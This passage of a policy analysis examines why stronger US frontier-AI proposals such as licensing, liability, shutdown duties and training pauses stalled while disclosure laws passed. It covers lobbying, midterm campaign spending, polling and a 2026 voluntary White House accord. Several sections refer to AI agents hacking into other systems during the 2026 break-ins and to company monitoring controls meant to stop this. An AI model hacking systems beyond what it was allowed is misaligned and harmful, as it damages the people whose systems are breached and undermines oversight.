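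The lack of a safety test is a good reason for caution about licensing, but it doesn't explain well why the other proposals failed. Strict liability doesn't need such a test, because a court only has to decide whether the model caused the harm and how much the victim lost. Even so, strict liability got no further than committee in the states. A shutdown capability is fairly easy to test by switching the model off. A pause needs a test to end, but not to begin.

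In June 2026, the US Commerce Department also restricted two Anthropic models without publishing any standard for how dangerous a model had to be before it could be restricted.

California has started to develop a pool of outside experts who could do the testing. In September 2026 it enacted SB 813, which lets a state agency officially recognise "independent verification organisations" that show expertise and independence and document their methods, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Developers don't have to hire any of them. But if these organisations develop tests that experts trust, opponents of licensing would lose one of their better arguments, and a future legislature could make the tests compulsory.

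### New agencies and committee turf

Licensing requires an agency, and a new agency would take work away from existing agencies and the congressional committees that oversee them, which gives those committees a reason to resist.

There is recent evidence that committee leaders protect their jurisdictions. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, had not ruled out a special panel on AI as of October. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against the panel to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. If committee leaders will fight over a panel that can only hold hearings and draft bills, they would probably fight harder over who oversees a licensing agency.

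The state bills give little support to the idea that proposals failed because they would have created new agencies. Wiener removed the new agency from SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. New York's disclosure law passed even though it created a new office. In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would use existing departments, and neither has left committee. Disputes over jurisdiction probably slow Congress down, but they have slowed bills with and without new agencies.

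Some opponents of an agency have a more principled reason. Ball warns that a central AI regulator could end up serving the companies it regulates, even if no one is corrupt. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 paper on technology law, argues that companies are more likely to capture legislation in this way when technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three are true of frontier AI. But the argument also counts against disclosure laws, because those companies help to write them too.

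### Trump, China and the calendar

Many people think strong regulation was possible under President Biden and became impossible under President Trump, who treats AI as a race with China. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump said at the White House in September 2026, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", and added that there would probably be no second place.

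The politics of AI safety changed around the start of 2025. The summit held in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit became the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in India in 2026. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Sam Altman went from recommending licensing to calling prior approval "disastrous".

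The most important failures came before Trump won the 2024 election, so his win does not explain them. Blumenthal and Hawley missed their own end-of-2023 deadline for a licensing bill while Biden was president and Democrats controlled the Senate. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 more than a month before the election, and some of the bill's most prominent opponents were Democrats in Congress. Experts told CSIS that even firm supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. EU negotiators never considered imposing duties on companies that rent out computing power, as SB 1047 did.

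Trump's government has supported some restrictions. After Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House briefly considered a compulsory review. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, described a process close to licensing, in which models are "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed in June made the process voluntary. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls.

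The change of president better explains why licensing did not recover in 2025 and 2026 than why it stalled in the first place. It may also partly explain why Hochul rewrote New York's RAISE Act, which she did while Trump was threatening to override state AI laws.

### Three and a half thousand lobbyists

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, searched federal disclosure forms for people who had lobbied on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) reports that their number rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 3,570 in 2025, when they made up 26% of all federal lobbyists. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hirings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce used the most lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

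These figures don't show how many of the 3,570 lobbyists opposed safety bills. Many of their clients were hospitals, banks, retailers and defence contractors, and the lobbyists also worked on many other subjects. Estimates also depend on the search terms. Truthout reports a count of 774 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2025, while Public Citizen's broader search found more than 1,000.

Spending has risen as well. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones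 en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods, so the growth rate is probably more reliable than the total.

None of this proves that lobbying influenced the outcome. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a declared expense does not show that any decision changed, and that a company can list a bill in its filing without saying whether it supports or opposes the bill. That omission matters a lot for AI because the companies disagree. Anthropic, which has supported several safety bills, spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years.

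The proposals may also have caused some of the lobbying. The number of lobbyists jumped in 2023, just as Congress began to discuss licensing. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but their numbers would look much the same if the proposals had attracted the lobbyists and then failed for other reasons.

Changes to a bill's text are better evidence. The training-data bill became weaker after specific groups raised specific objections. The cuts to SB 53 and Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act likewise followed pressure from opponents or AI companies.

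Lobbyists can also influence a bill before anyone writes it. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* described in 2024 how lobbyists built trust with members and their staff by offering to answer technical questions without asking for a vote. Sceptics said that universities and nonprofits could not keep up. Safety groups use the method too, but with far fewer people. The lobbyist who called it "incredibly powerful" worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of SB 1047's sponsors.

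Outsiders have had a more equal chance in some settings. The experts Newsom appointed after his veto received more than 60 comments on their draft, at least a quarter each from academics, industry and civil society, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53 lost its audit requirement only later, after the bargaining had moved back to the capitol.

Lobbying therefore convincingly explains how bills lost particular clauses. It explains much less about the failure of the Center for AI Policy's act, which found no sponsor and so gave companies little reason to lobby against it.

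### An expensive primary in Manhattan

Campaign money is harder to dismiss than lobbying, because a legislator can lose a seat over it. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favors light federal regulation. A rival network, Public First, has support from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and favors stricter rules.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries for the 2026 elections. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), $21.3 million of that was spent on the race of one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives slightly different figures, with about $15 million spent for Bores and $8 million against him. Bores lost even though his side had nearly twice as much money.

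His defeat might still have frightened other legislators, although two who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress in November. The Manhattan race also seems to have hurt the winning side. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, and only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to Sledge's analysis.

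Both sides claimed victory. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races (85%) and Public First's won 10 of 17 (59%), but comparing these rates is nearly useless because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its help. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that the industry's funds had struggled to turn spending into victories.

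### What voters wanted

Polls suggest that the public supports strong regulation, so the failure of the stronger proposals needs another explanation, such as lobbying. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University survey, 86% of Americans favoured making AI developers meet "independent safety standards" even if this slowed AI development. Because the question mentioned a tradeoff, the result is more informative than most polling on AI, since nearly everybody supports safety when no tradeoff is involved. A 2025 survey for the organisation Fathom found that 56% would trust "independent subject matter experts" to develop the rules.

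These poll questions don't show which rule people want. A person who favours independent safety standards might want a federal licence, an Illinois audit or a voluntary code. The questions don't cover strict liability or a pause on training, and support for either could be much lower once a pollster explained what it involved. The stronger proposals clearly didn't fail for lack of public support for doing more, but these results don't show that 86% of Americans support licensing.

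People also tend to vote on what they can see, such as a data centre near their home, rather than on a catastrophic risk from a future model. In an NBC exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. According to Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. Because that question combined AI with data centres, a voter angry about her electricity bill and a voter afraid of a rogue superintelligence could both have said yes. On the same day, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Politicians can therefore respond to public anger about AI by restricting data centres, without addressing frontier safety.

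### Did the advocates choose disclosure?

Some supporters describe disclosure as a first step. If they had planned it that way, they would probably have asked for disclosure before the stronger measures.

Wiener, Bores and the Center for AI Policy all asked for stronger rules first, and disclosure was what they could still get. Wiener proposed a shutdown duty and a ban on unreasonably risky releases, then turned to disclosure after Newsom vetoed them. Bores got his ban through both chambers, but Hochul had it removed. The Center for AI Policy first proposed four kinds of permit and only later promoted smaller measures.

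Wiener, now a congressman-elect, wants to go beyond disclosure to federal safety standards that outsiders verify, with fines for companies that violate them, according to Crowell & Moring. SB 53 has no such standards. Illinois has already added audits to the rules it borrowed from California and New York. That is some evidence, though from only one state, that disclosure can lead to stronger rules, at least where Congress has not pre-empted them.

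### After the break-ins

Safety campaigners sometimes say that governments will act only after an accident. The break-ins of 2026 are a partial test.

Stronger bills followed, including Sanders and Casar's ban, introduced in September. Crowell & Moring also lists two bills that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. The AI Kill Switch Act is weaker evidence, because its text was written before the Hugging Face attack was disclosed.

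The government's main response was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised four things:

- controls that monitor its models during training and use, including controls to keep them from hacking into other systems
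- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems

On paper, the accord is stricter than some of the state laws. An auditor would check whether Tern's safeguards work, not only whether Tern followed its own framework, as in Illinois. The two-day pathogen test and the vice-president's quiet afternoon might well fail that audit. The accord also covers training, which matters because several of the 2026 breaches began before release.

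But Tern could ignore the auditor, or hire a more agreeable one, without any financial penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord is not a law and sets up no common auditor or single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The text does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and six companies would find it awkward to argue later that their own promises were impossible to keep.

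The accidents changed what members of Congress proposed and what companies were willing to promise, but they produced no federal statute in the four months after the attack, a short time for Congress. The break-ins also killed nobody, and Washington might respond differently to an attack that shut down hospitals. Still, the summer shows that a serious warning was not enough by itself to produce a statute while the president preferred voluntary measures.

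Governments sometimes act without an accident. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's audit law on 6 July, five days before the Hugging Face attack began, and the export controls followed a report by researchers who had found a fault in a test.

### What the midterms change

In January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They will choose the committee chairs, decide which bills get a hearing and a vote, and be able to demand documents and testimony from AI companies. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) adds that they can use spending negotiations and block Trump's nominees.

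Finding the votes to pass a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so unless Democrats change the rules, they need four Republicans even if they all vote together. A spokesman for Leading the Future reminded advocates of the 60-vote rule just after the election. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody votes, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

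Some measures might win the votes of four Republican senators. Hawley has already sponsored bills on compulsory testing and liability, and audits have had Republican support in the states. A training pause looks very unlikely to win the 11 Republican votes needed to override a Trump veto. The new majority can therefore force votes on the stronger proposals, and perhaps pass a few, but any that become law will probably be ones Trump is willing to sign.

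Democrats could also attach an AI measure to a bill the president does not want to veto. In November, Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding limits on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill. The same method might work for incident reporting or a narrow emergency power. Creating a licensing agency this way would be harder, because it needs its own staff, budget and rules and would give opponents more to object to.

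Some business leaders now want more than disclosure as well. Lau and colleagues report that one such group, the Leadership Now Project, has called for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. That gives Republicans a source of support outside the safety movement for stronger rules.

States may move first again. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. But party alone is a poor predictor of what a governor will sign. Among Democratic governors, Newsom vetoed a shutdown requirement, Hochul removed a ban, and Pritzker signed the country's first law requiring audits of frontier developers.
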